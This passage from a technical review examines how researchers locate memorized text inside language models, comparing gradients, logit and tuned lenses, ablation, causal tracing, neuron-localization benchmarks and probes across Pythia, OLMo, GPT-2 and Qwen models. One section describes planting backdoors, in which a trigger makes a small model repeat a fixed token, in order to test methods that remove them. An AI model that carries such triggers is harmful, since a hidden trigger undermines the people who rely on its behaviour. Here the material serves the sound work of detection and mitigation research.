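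The noise changed the kinds of text some models could still recite. At the strongest setting, the share of free text among the sequences Pythia-12B recited fell from 8.6% to 3.8%, while in OLMo3-32B it stayed at 47.7%. The categories are rough, though, since Pythia's "structural" group includes Enron emails and European Parliament proceedings as well as code, and a set of mathematics problems counts as free text.

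### Which heads memorized text depends on

In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer. They then checked how much of a memorized continuation changed. The paper prints the importance of a head in a form that amounts to

importance = (1/N) · Σ I(pₖ = tₖ)

where tₖ is the k-th token of the original continuation, pₖ is the token the model writes without the head, and I equals 1 when they match. As printed, the formula has the wrong sign. A head whose removal changed nothing would score 1, the maximum, yet the paper treats high scores as a sign of importance.

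The mistake appears to be only in the formula. According to the appendix, a score of 0.15, the average for first-layer heads in the 1B OLMo1 model, means that 15% of the output tokens changed. The average in the 7B model was 0.05. If the scores measured matching tokens instead, removing a typical first-layer head from the 7B model would have changed 95% of the recited tokens, which is hard to believe. The reported scores are therefore probably 1 minus the printed expression, and the ranking of the heads still holds.

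For each domain, such as code or Wikipedia, the researchers listed the 20% of heads with the highest scores. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. Two random lists would overlap by about 11%, because they would share 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of all heads and cover 36% between them. Examples from the same domain overlapped by 58 to 97%. Different domains overlapped by 19% on average in OLMo2-13B and by 15% in Pythia-12B, not far above chance.

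In OLMo2-13B, 10 of the 1,600 attention heads (0.62%) were important in more than 90% of domains, compared with two of 1,440 (0.14%) in Pythia-12B. Most heads shared between domains were in the early-middle layers of both models. OLMo2 also had some in the middle-to-later layers, while in Pythia their number declined steadily toward the final layers.

Average layer importance followed a similar profile in models of the same family, with a similarity close to 0.9 among Pythia models. The three OLMo generations also resembled one another, while StarCoder was the least similar to the other models. Chen and colleagues conclude that each family's training recipe shapes its memorization structure, and that no structure is common to all models. They suggest that early layers prepare exact recall and later layers turn it into output probabilities.

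However, they removed heads only while the model was reciting memorized text. Without the same test on other text, we can't tell whether the shared heads are specific to recall or needed for writing any text. The family profiles have the same weakness. When Lad and colleagues swapped the last two layers, Pythia models broke down on ordinary text while GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions, so families differ in which layers they depend on even when they aren't reciting memorized text.

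### Leaked answers in Qwen2.5-Math

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of contaminated benchmarks, found a clearer difference between recalled answers and ordinary ones. The Qwen2.5-Math models, which specialize in mathematics, had improved on standard tests after reinforcement learning with random or even incorrect rewards. Researchers suspected that the test questions had been in the models' original training data and that reinforcement learning merely brought out memorized answers. The study looked for this recall inside the 7B model, which has 28 layers numbered from 0. It counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards.

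In one example where the answer was "4", the logit lens first showed a signal for it in the output of the layer 19 MLP. The signal weakened in layers 21 and 22, and the MLP in layer 23 then added "4" strongly. When the model answered incorrectly on another attempt, the MLPs in layers 23 to 25 still pushed toward "4", but the signal in layer 19 was weaker. Two further questions showed the same sequence.

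Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, which showed no sign of having memorized the tests, had no such pattern. Their answers stayed improbable until the last few layers, whether or not they were correct, as the account of ordinary prediction would suggest. If Qwen2.5-Math's final phase also takes up about a fifth of its depth, it begins around layer 22, so the strong push in layer 23 comes at the usual depth and the signal in layer 19 is unusually early. Yan and colleagues call layers 18 to 20 middle layers, though they fall at the start of the model's last third.

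They also put the original MLP weights back into some layers of the trained model. Accuracy on leaked questions from two tests changed as follows:

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 78% | 50% |
| After reinforcement learning | 98% | 88% |
| After, with layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| After, with layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |

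Restoring the original weights in layers 18 to 20 undid more of the gain. But a model with the new weights only in layers 18 to 22 scored 46% on MinervaMath, lower than the original model, so the changes in those layers weren't enough to produce the gain on their own. These tests also don't show where the model first stored the answers, because they reverse only the changes from reinforcement learning.

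The original model was supposed to have failed all of these questions, yet the first row of the table shows it scoring 78% and 50% on them. Its answers presumably vary between attempts, so some of the questions labelled as leaked may be ones it could sometimes solve anyway.

Yan and colleagues used "stable" questions, which the model answered correctly both before and after reinforcement learning, as a comparison within the same model. Restoring the old weights hardly affected accuracy on these questions, which they take as evidence that layers 18 to 20 are specialized for memory and not needed for reasoning. But the model would also answer the most firmly memorized questions in a leaked test correctly both times. A better comparison is LiveMathBench, a newer test thought to be free of leaks, where accuracy stayed at 70% through all the changes.

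The pattern may be limited to this family. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, restoring layers 18 to 20 reduced accuracy on 38 leaked questions from 39.5% to 2.6%. Qwen3-8B looked similar under the logit lens, but copying activations between its trained and original versions gave results like those of the uncontaminated models.

### The predictability problem

The studies of memorized text differ in what they measure and what they compare it with:

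| Study | Measurement | Memorized text | Comparison text | Equally predictable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stoehr and colleagues | Gradient shares, GPT-Neo 125M | 42% in lower third, 21% in upper | 20% and 35% | No |
| Eichin and colleagues | Self-alignment, Pythia-1B | Highest in MLP layers | About half as high there | No |
| Haviv and colleagues | Logit lens, GPT-2 and BERT | Ends above 0.6 after a late rise | Ends near 0.2, phases less distinct | No |
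| Menta and colleagues | Bypassing attention in layers 18–24 of 24, GPT-Neo 1.3B | Recall falls | Benchmark scores barely change | No, different tasks |
| Huang, Yang and Potts | Moving internal states between two models, Pythia | Memorizing model's weights matter most in layers 1–4 of 12 | Control model's weights reproduce over half the effect in most layers | Same text, different confidence |
| Lasy, Knees and Woltran | Disrupting 141 connections, GPT-Neo 125M | Accuracy falls from 97% to 13%; layers not given | Similar sentence with the same next token | Partly |
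| Dentan and colleagues | Attention that identifies a class, Pythia 12B | Peaks in layer 6 (guessed) or 36 (recalled) of 36 | Peaks in middle layers | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Logit lens, 20 models | Large lead in later layers | Same late rise, much lower | No, least predictable text |
| Yan and colleagues | Logit lens, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Signal in layer 19 of 28 | Last few layers, in other models | Not matched |

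In most of these comparisons, as with the GPT-Neo gradients, the memorized text is also easier to predict. Word frequency may be one reason besides memory. Chen and colleagues found that unmemorized sequences more often had low token frequencies, and frequent tokens are the ones models promote in their first layers.

The figures from Gupta and colleagues show how large this effect could be. Suppose function words reach first place at layer 5 and content words at layer 20, in memorized and unmemorized text alike. If function words make up 60% of the memorized text and 30% of the control text, the average layer is 11 for the memorized text (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20) and 15.5 for the control (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 20). Memorized tokens would appear to reach first place 4.5 layers earlier, even though each type of word does so at the same layer in both texts.

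To control for this, researchers could pair each memorized token with an unmemorized one that has the same final probability, a similar frequency and an equally long run of correct predictions before it. If the two still differed at layer 10 or 20, confidence couldn't be the reason. This comparison allows for memory affecting confidence, and tests whether a model reaches a probability of, say, 0.95 differently when it recalls a word than when it infers the word from context.

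None of the studies in the table does this, but some do part of it. Huang, Yang and Potts hold the wording constant by comparing two models on the same passage, and Eichin and colleagues account for the loss in their classifier. The facts that Haviv and colleagues tested ended at about the same probability as ordinary text.

### Randomly chosen training text

Dai and colleagues come closest to the missing control. They choose at random which texts a model trains on, so these should be no easier than the held-out ones at the start. They then calculate

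difference = (change in trained-on text) − (change in held-out text)

for two scores at each layer. One is how well a simple classifier can predict the next token from the layer's vectors, and the other is how well the logit lens does. Subtracting the change in held-out text removes anything the training did to text in general.

In one experiment, Qwen2-7B was fine-tuned on 64 worked solutions to MATH-500 problems, and another 64 were kept for comparison. Before fine-tuning, the loss could not be used to tell the two groups apart. Afterward, the logit-lens score in the deep layers had risen by 0.182 more for the trained-on solutions than for the others, equivalent to about 20% more probability per token. The classifier score had risen by only 0.042 more. Fine-tuning therefore did more to make the correct token readable by the model's final step than to increase the information about that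 token that a simple classifier could find.

This suggests that training causes some of memorized text's lead in the late layers, since the two groups of solutions started out level. It doesn't show that recall uses a special pathway, because training made the solutions more probable as well as familiar, and any rise in a token's final probability must appear in the upper layers of a logit lens. The model had also trained on these solutions only briefly, and the experiment didn't require it to recite them.

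Comparison with held-out text also helps distinguish a general change from an effect of practice. When Dai and colleagues trained the same model with rewards for correct final answers, its loss rose by 0.56 on solutions to the practised problems and by the same amount, to within 0.01, on held-out solutions. Without the held-out solutions, the rise could have been mistaken for an effect of practising those problems.

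One study used activation patching to look for the layers involved, but only after a different kind of training, which rewards a model for reconstructing texts it may have seen. In Tulu 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the difference between trained-on and held-out text emerged between layers 8 and 20 on one set of problems. On another set, the patching showed only that the difference emerged after layer 8.

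Text for a fully matched comparison already exists. In the Wikipedia experiment by Cooper and colleagues, OLMo 2 32B perfectly completed roughly 90 ten-token continuations it had not memorized and about 375 from passages it had trained on. Some of the 375 are probably good guesses too, which would make any difference between the groups look smaller than it is. Chen, Han and Miyao included the same model in their study, so researchers could apply the logit lens, the noise test and the head ablation to both groups.

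## Do different measurements locate the same thing?

Gradients, the logit lens and ablation could point to different layers of the same model even if the texts were perfectly matched. Stoehr and colleagues found a mild case of this in GPT-Neo 125M, where activation patching identified different components than gradients did. The same kind of disagreement can occur in a model with only three weights.

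### A model with three weights

Suppose each layer of a model multiplies its input by one weight:

y = w₃ · w₂ · w₁ · x

With x = 1, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 1 and w₃ = 4, the output y is 2. The gradient of y with respect to each weight is the product of the input and the other two weights, so for w₁ it is 1 × 1 × 4 = 4.

| Layer | Weight | Gradient | Running value after the layer | Output if the weight is zero |
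| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

All three measurements are correct, but they give different results. The gradient is largest in layer 1 because layer 3 multiplies any change made in layer 1 by four. The running value, a rough counterpart of the logit lens, reaches its final level only in layer 3. Zeroing any of the weights reduces the output to 0, so ablation doesn't favour any layer.

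The gradient ranking also depends on how the weights are scaled in each layer, even when the model's output is the same. If w₁ and w₃ swap values, the model still doubles its input, but the gradients become 0.5, 2 and 4, so layer 3 now ranks highest. Similarly, multiplying an attention head's value matrix by ten and dividing its output matrix by ten leaves the head's output unchanged, but makes the value matrix's gradient ten times smaller and the output matrix's gradient ten times larger. The ratio between the gradients for memorized and control text stays the same within each matrix, so comparing the two kinds of text in one matrix is safer than ranking matrices or layers against one another.

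Ablation makes every layer look essential in this example because the layers form a chain, but it can make them all look unimportant when they can replace one another. Suppose a model outputs "ear" whenever the word's score exceeds 1, and layers 5 and 9 each add 2 to that score. Removing either layer leaves a score of 2, so the model still outputs "ear", even though the two layers together supply the whole score.

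### What the logit lens can miss

If a lower layer represents "ear" in a form that the final step can't yet read, the logit lens misses it. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced to address this, adds a learned translation for each layer:

tuned lens at layer ℓ = U · LayerNorm( A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ) )

The model stays frozen while training adjusts the matrix A(ℓ) and the vector b(ℓ) to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones.

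The translation can considerably change the layer at which a prediction seems to appear. On a sample text in GPT-Neo 2.7B, which has 32 layers, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, but the tuned lens did. Lombardo and colleagues' trained corrections had a similar effect in newer models.

The three-weight model shows how such a correction can also place a prediction too early. After layer 1, the learned translation would multiply by 4, giving the right answer two layers before the running value reaches it. A lens trained on the input itself would learn to multiply by 2 and give the right answer before any layer had run. Later transformer layers do more than a linear translation can reproduce, so the error should be less extreme in practice.

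So for idioms, the layer where a word first becomes the top prediction is only a rough guide to when the model retrieves it. Haviv and colleagues used a projection without a learned translation. With a tuned lens, memorized words might reach first place before layer 20 of GPT-2 large's 36, which would strengthen the case for early retrieval. But a tuned lens learns from ordinary text, so it could miss anything peculiar to memorized phrases and translate idioms badly.

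### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers have often tested a claim about where a model stores a fact by editing the model there. They reason that if changing layer 6 changes the fact, the fact was presumably stored in layer 6. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly.

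To locate each fact they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". Then they restored the original MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p original − p noised)

In this example, the original probability was 0.923, and adding noise lowered it to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.46, the effect would be about 0.5. Popular editing methods change layers 4 to 9, but for many facts the effect was largest in other layers.

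Hase and colleagues then used one of those methods, ROME, to replace each fact with a false one by changing a single MLP matrix. If the success of an edit depended on where tracing located the fact, edits should have worked best in layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

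These percentages are less striking given that ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failures in the last layer. But the result also held across four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

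Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them do, so an edit in one layer can override information the model accumulates in others. Tracing shows which internal vectors carry a fact, while editing shows where a change can alter the answer. By the same reasoning, Stoehr and colleagues' success in unlearning paragraphs by changing high-gradient weights is weak evidence that those weights stored the paragraphs. But facts with short answers may behave differently from 50-token passages.

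### Planting a memory in known weights

Testing a localization method directly requires knowing in advance where the information is stored. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2023, published at NAACL 2024), Chang, Thomason and Jia met this requirement by planting the information themselves.

They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they randomly chose a small share of a model's MLP neurons (the individual numbers in an MLP's expanded vector) across all layers, and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorized the sentence. They then counted how many of these neurons each method found.

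Their second benchmark used text the models had already memorized, including 505 passages for each of two Pythia models. The researchers removed the neurons that a method selected for one passage and measured how many of its tokens the model still predicted correctly, given the true preceding text. They also measured this accuracy on the other memorized passages, which the removal should have left intact.

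"Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?" compares five methods for finding the neurons responsible for a memorized passage. Zero-Out removes neurons one at a time and records the change in loss. Activations multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the activations grow from zero to their actual values. Slimming and Hard Concrete both learn a mask that switches off as many neurons as possible while keeping the passage predictable. Hard Concrete also pushes each mask value toward fully on or fully off.

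These are the results for Pythia-2.8B, with information planted in 0.1% of the neurons and each method selecting 0.1%. For the deletion test, each method selected 0.5%:

| Method | Planted neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target passage | Accuracy lost on other memorized passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard Concrete | 48.5% | 53.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Slimming | 48.3% | 45.1 points | 7.0 points |
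| Activations | 21.6% | 25.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Integrated Gradients | 18.0% | 30.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Zero-Out | 16.5% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

All five methods did far better than chance, and the two that learn masks ranked highest on both benchmarks. The benchmarks ranked the methods in only roughly the same order, although Chang and colleagues report that the order was the same. In this model, Activations was third at finding planted neurons and last at deleting passages. The order was more consistent in GPT-2 XL.

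Zero-Out did poorly even though it measures the effect of removal directly. It removes one neuron at a time, so it can't detect neurons that compensate for one another. The masks did better, probably because they switch off many neurons together. Activations performed worst in the GPT-2 models, finding only 7.5 to 11.1% of the planted neurons in the same test. Haviv and colleagues ranked MLP contributions by almost the same quantity, so the ten largest, which they removed, may not have been the most responsible for recalling an idiom.

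None of the methods isolated a single passage. Removing the neurons that Hard Concrete selected for one mailing address in GPT-2 XL also impaired the model's recall of other addresses, and there was similar overlap among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the method is imprecise or the model uses shared neurons for related texts.

The benchmarks can't show which layers matter, because each method selected the same share of neurons in every layer. When the researchers let the methods select freely across layers, the methods found fewer of the planted neurons. Part of this drop occurred because the information was planted evenly, which favors taking an equal share from each layer. But the methods would also find fewer if scores ran higher in some layers for reasons unrelated to the planted sentence, as gradients do in the three-weight model.

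In one experiment on the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, Chang and colleagues removed about 300 neurons, either spread across all layers but the first or taken from a single layer. Spreading the removals erased the target passage more effectively than removing neurons from any single layer except the first. Removing them from the first layer also damaged other memorized passages. They concluded that the model stores memorized text across many layers. The comparison favours spreading, though, because spreading removes only the six or so highest-scoring neurons in each layer, while single-layer removal goes down to the layer's 300th-highest. The experiment provides good evidence against storage in one layer, but little about whether the lower or upper layers contribute more.

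### Removing weights instead of neurons

*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compared these five neuron-based methods with six that remove individual weights. Removing single weights can be more precise because a neuron may serve many purposes through its different connections. On the Pythia models, the best weight-based methods reduced memorization more than the best neuron-based ones.

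The researchers developed the methods on small models with planted memories. Some were "noise", meaning training sequences with random errors that the model learned to reproduce. Others were "backdoors", in which a trigger makes the model repeat one fixed token. These are the results for a four-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, where lower numbers are better:

| Method | Noise recalled | Perplexity | Backdoors recalled | Perplexity |
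| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No removal | 13.1% | 56.9 | 100% | 63.2 |
| Activations (neurons) | 0% | 58.9 | 100% | 63.2 |
| Hard Concrete (neurons) | 0% | 69.9 | 100% | 63.0 |
| Highest gradients within each layer (weights) | 0.2% | 58.8 | 93.5% | 190.0 |
| Highest gradients across all layers (weights) | 0.4% | 71.5 | 100% | 612.5 |
| Subnet (weights) | 0% | 60.4 | 96.8% | 109.8 |
| BalancedSubnet (weights) | 0% | 57.2 | 0% | 71.9 |

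The two gradient methods differ mainly in whether they rank weights within each layer or across the whole model. Ranking across the model removed no more of the memorized text and harmed ordinary prediction much more. A weight with a large gradient compared with the rest of the model may therefore matter for all text. The difference nearly disappeared in models trained on number sequences, but it is still another reason for caution when comparing raw gradients between layers.

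Subnet learns which weights are needed to produce a memorized sequence and removes them. BalancedSubnet does the same but also penalizes choosing weights needed for other text. In a four-layer model trained on number sequences, both removed almost all the backdoors, but accuracy on ordinary sequences fell from 97% to 62% with Subnet and stayed at 97% with BalancedSubnet. Many of the weights that appeared to hold the memory under Subnet were therefore ones the model needed for ordinary sequences.

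How well a method worked also depended on the kind of memory. The Activations and Hard Concrete methods removed nearly all the backdoors in the number model and none in the language model. Sakarvadia and colleagues planted artificial sequences in very small models, so a method that works there may not be the best for finding a paragraph or an idiom.

### A trace of memorization that recall barely uses

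A researcher can also train a classifier, or probe, on a model's internal vectors without changing the model. Rupa and Andy (2026) did this in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* to find out whether memorized passages have something in common. They trained a linear probe to separate several memorized passages, mostly licences and web boilerplate, from unmemorized paraphrases, then tested it on a passage left out of training. To allow for differences that any two texts might have, they subtracted the accuracy of a similar probe trained to separate two sets of unmemorized paraphrases.

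In the six-layer Pythia-70M, the resulting gap reached 0.643 after layer 4, so the probe could recognise memorized passages it had not been trained on. The researchers then removed the direction in the residual stream that the probe relied on. The gap fell to 0.161 at that layer and partly returned by layer 6. The model still recited the passages, and the log-probability of the memorized tokens fell by only 0.053 to 0.116, which makes each token about 5 to 11% less probable.

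A layer can therefore contain a clear sign of memorization that recall hardly depends on. Barez and colleagues likewise urge researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network. The sign may also not be specific to memory, because the model predicts the memorized passages much better than the paraphrases. An untrained Pythia-70M, which can't have memorized anything, had an average gap of 0.188, compared with 0.323 after training. The untrained model's gap was largest in layer 1 and vanished by layer 6, so the trained model's gap in the later layers is better evidence of memorization.

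The probe also doesn't identify a consistent layer:

| Model | Number of memorized passages | Layer with the largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 7 | 4 of 6 |
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Pythia-70M | 30, confirmed in the training data | 3 of 6 |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 11 of 12 |
| Pythia-410M | 7 | 9 of 24 |
| Pythia-1B | 7 | 11 of 16 |
| GPT-2 medium | 7 | 21 of 24 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 11 of 32 |

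The first two rows differ by a single passage, a line of Python code, yet the peak moves from the middle of the model to the end. With so few passages, the exact layer of the peak means very little.

Rupa and Andy also trained Pythia-70M to make memorized passages and paraphrases look alike along the probe's direction in all six layers. This lowered the log-probability of memorized tokens by 3.25 on average, which is equivalent to dividing a token's probability by about 26. Removing the direction from layer 4 had barely affected recall. Training may have had a larger effect partly because it targeted every layer, but it could also have suppressed recall by changing something else, as in the editing experiments on facts.

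After this training, a new probe on the last layer classified every passage wrongly. Reversing its answers would make them all correct, so the training had only changed the direction of the information, not erased it.

### What each measurement supports

The following table lists what a strong result at one layer supports, and what it leaves open:

| Measurement | What it supports | What it leaves open |
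| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameter gradient | A small change to this layer's weights would alter the prediction | Whether training stored the text there |
| Simulated training updates | Training on the text changes its loss through this layer | Whether recall needs the change, as with Pythia-1B's embeddings |
| Logit lens | The model's final step could already read the word here | Whether lower layers held it in another form |
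| Tuned lens | A linear translation can recover the final prediction from this layer | Whether the model had already worked it out |
| Probe | The vectors here differ between memorized and other text | Whether recall uses the difference |
| Activation patching | The vector carries information that can change the output | Which weights produced it |
| Ablation that spares ordinary prediction | Recall depends on this component more than ordinary text does | Whether the component stores the text or passes it on |

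If a model can still recall a passage after researchers remove a layer, that layer isn't necessary for recalling the passage, though it may contain a copy of it.

The evidence for a location is stronger when different measurements agree. Maini and colleagues found such agreement for mislabelled images. Gradients supported the results of retraining single layers, as did tests that replaced layers with versions from earlier in training. None of the paragraph and idiom studies combines gradients, a tuned lens and selective ablation on the same passages in the same model.
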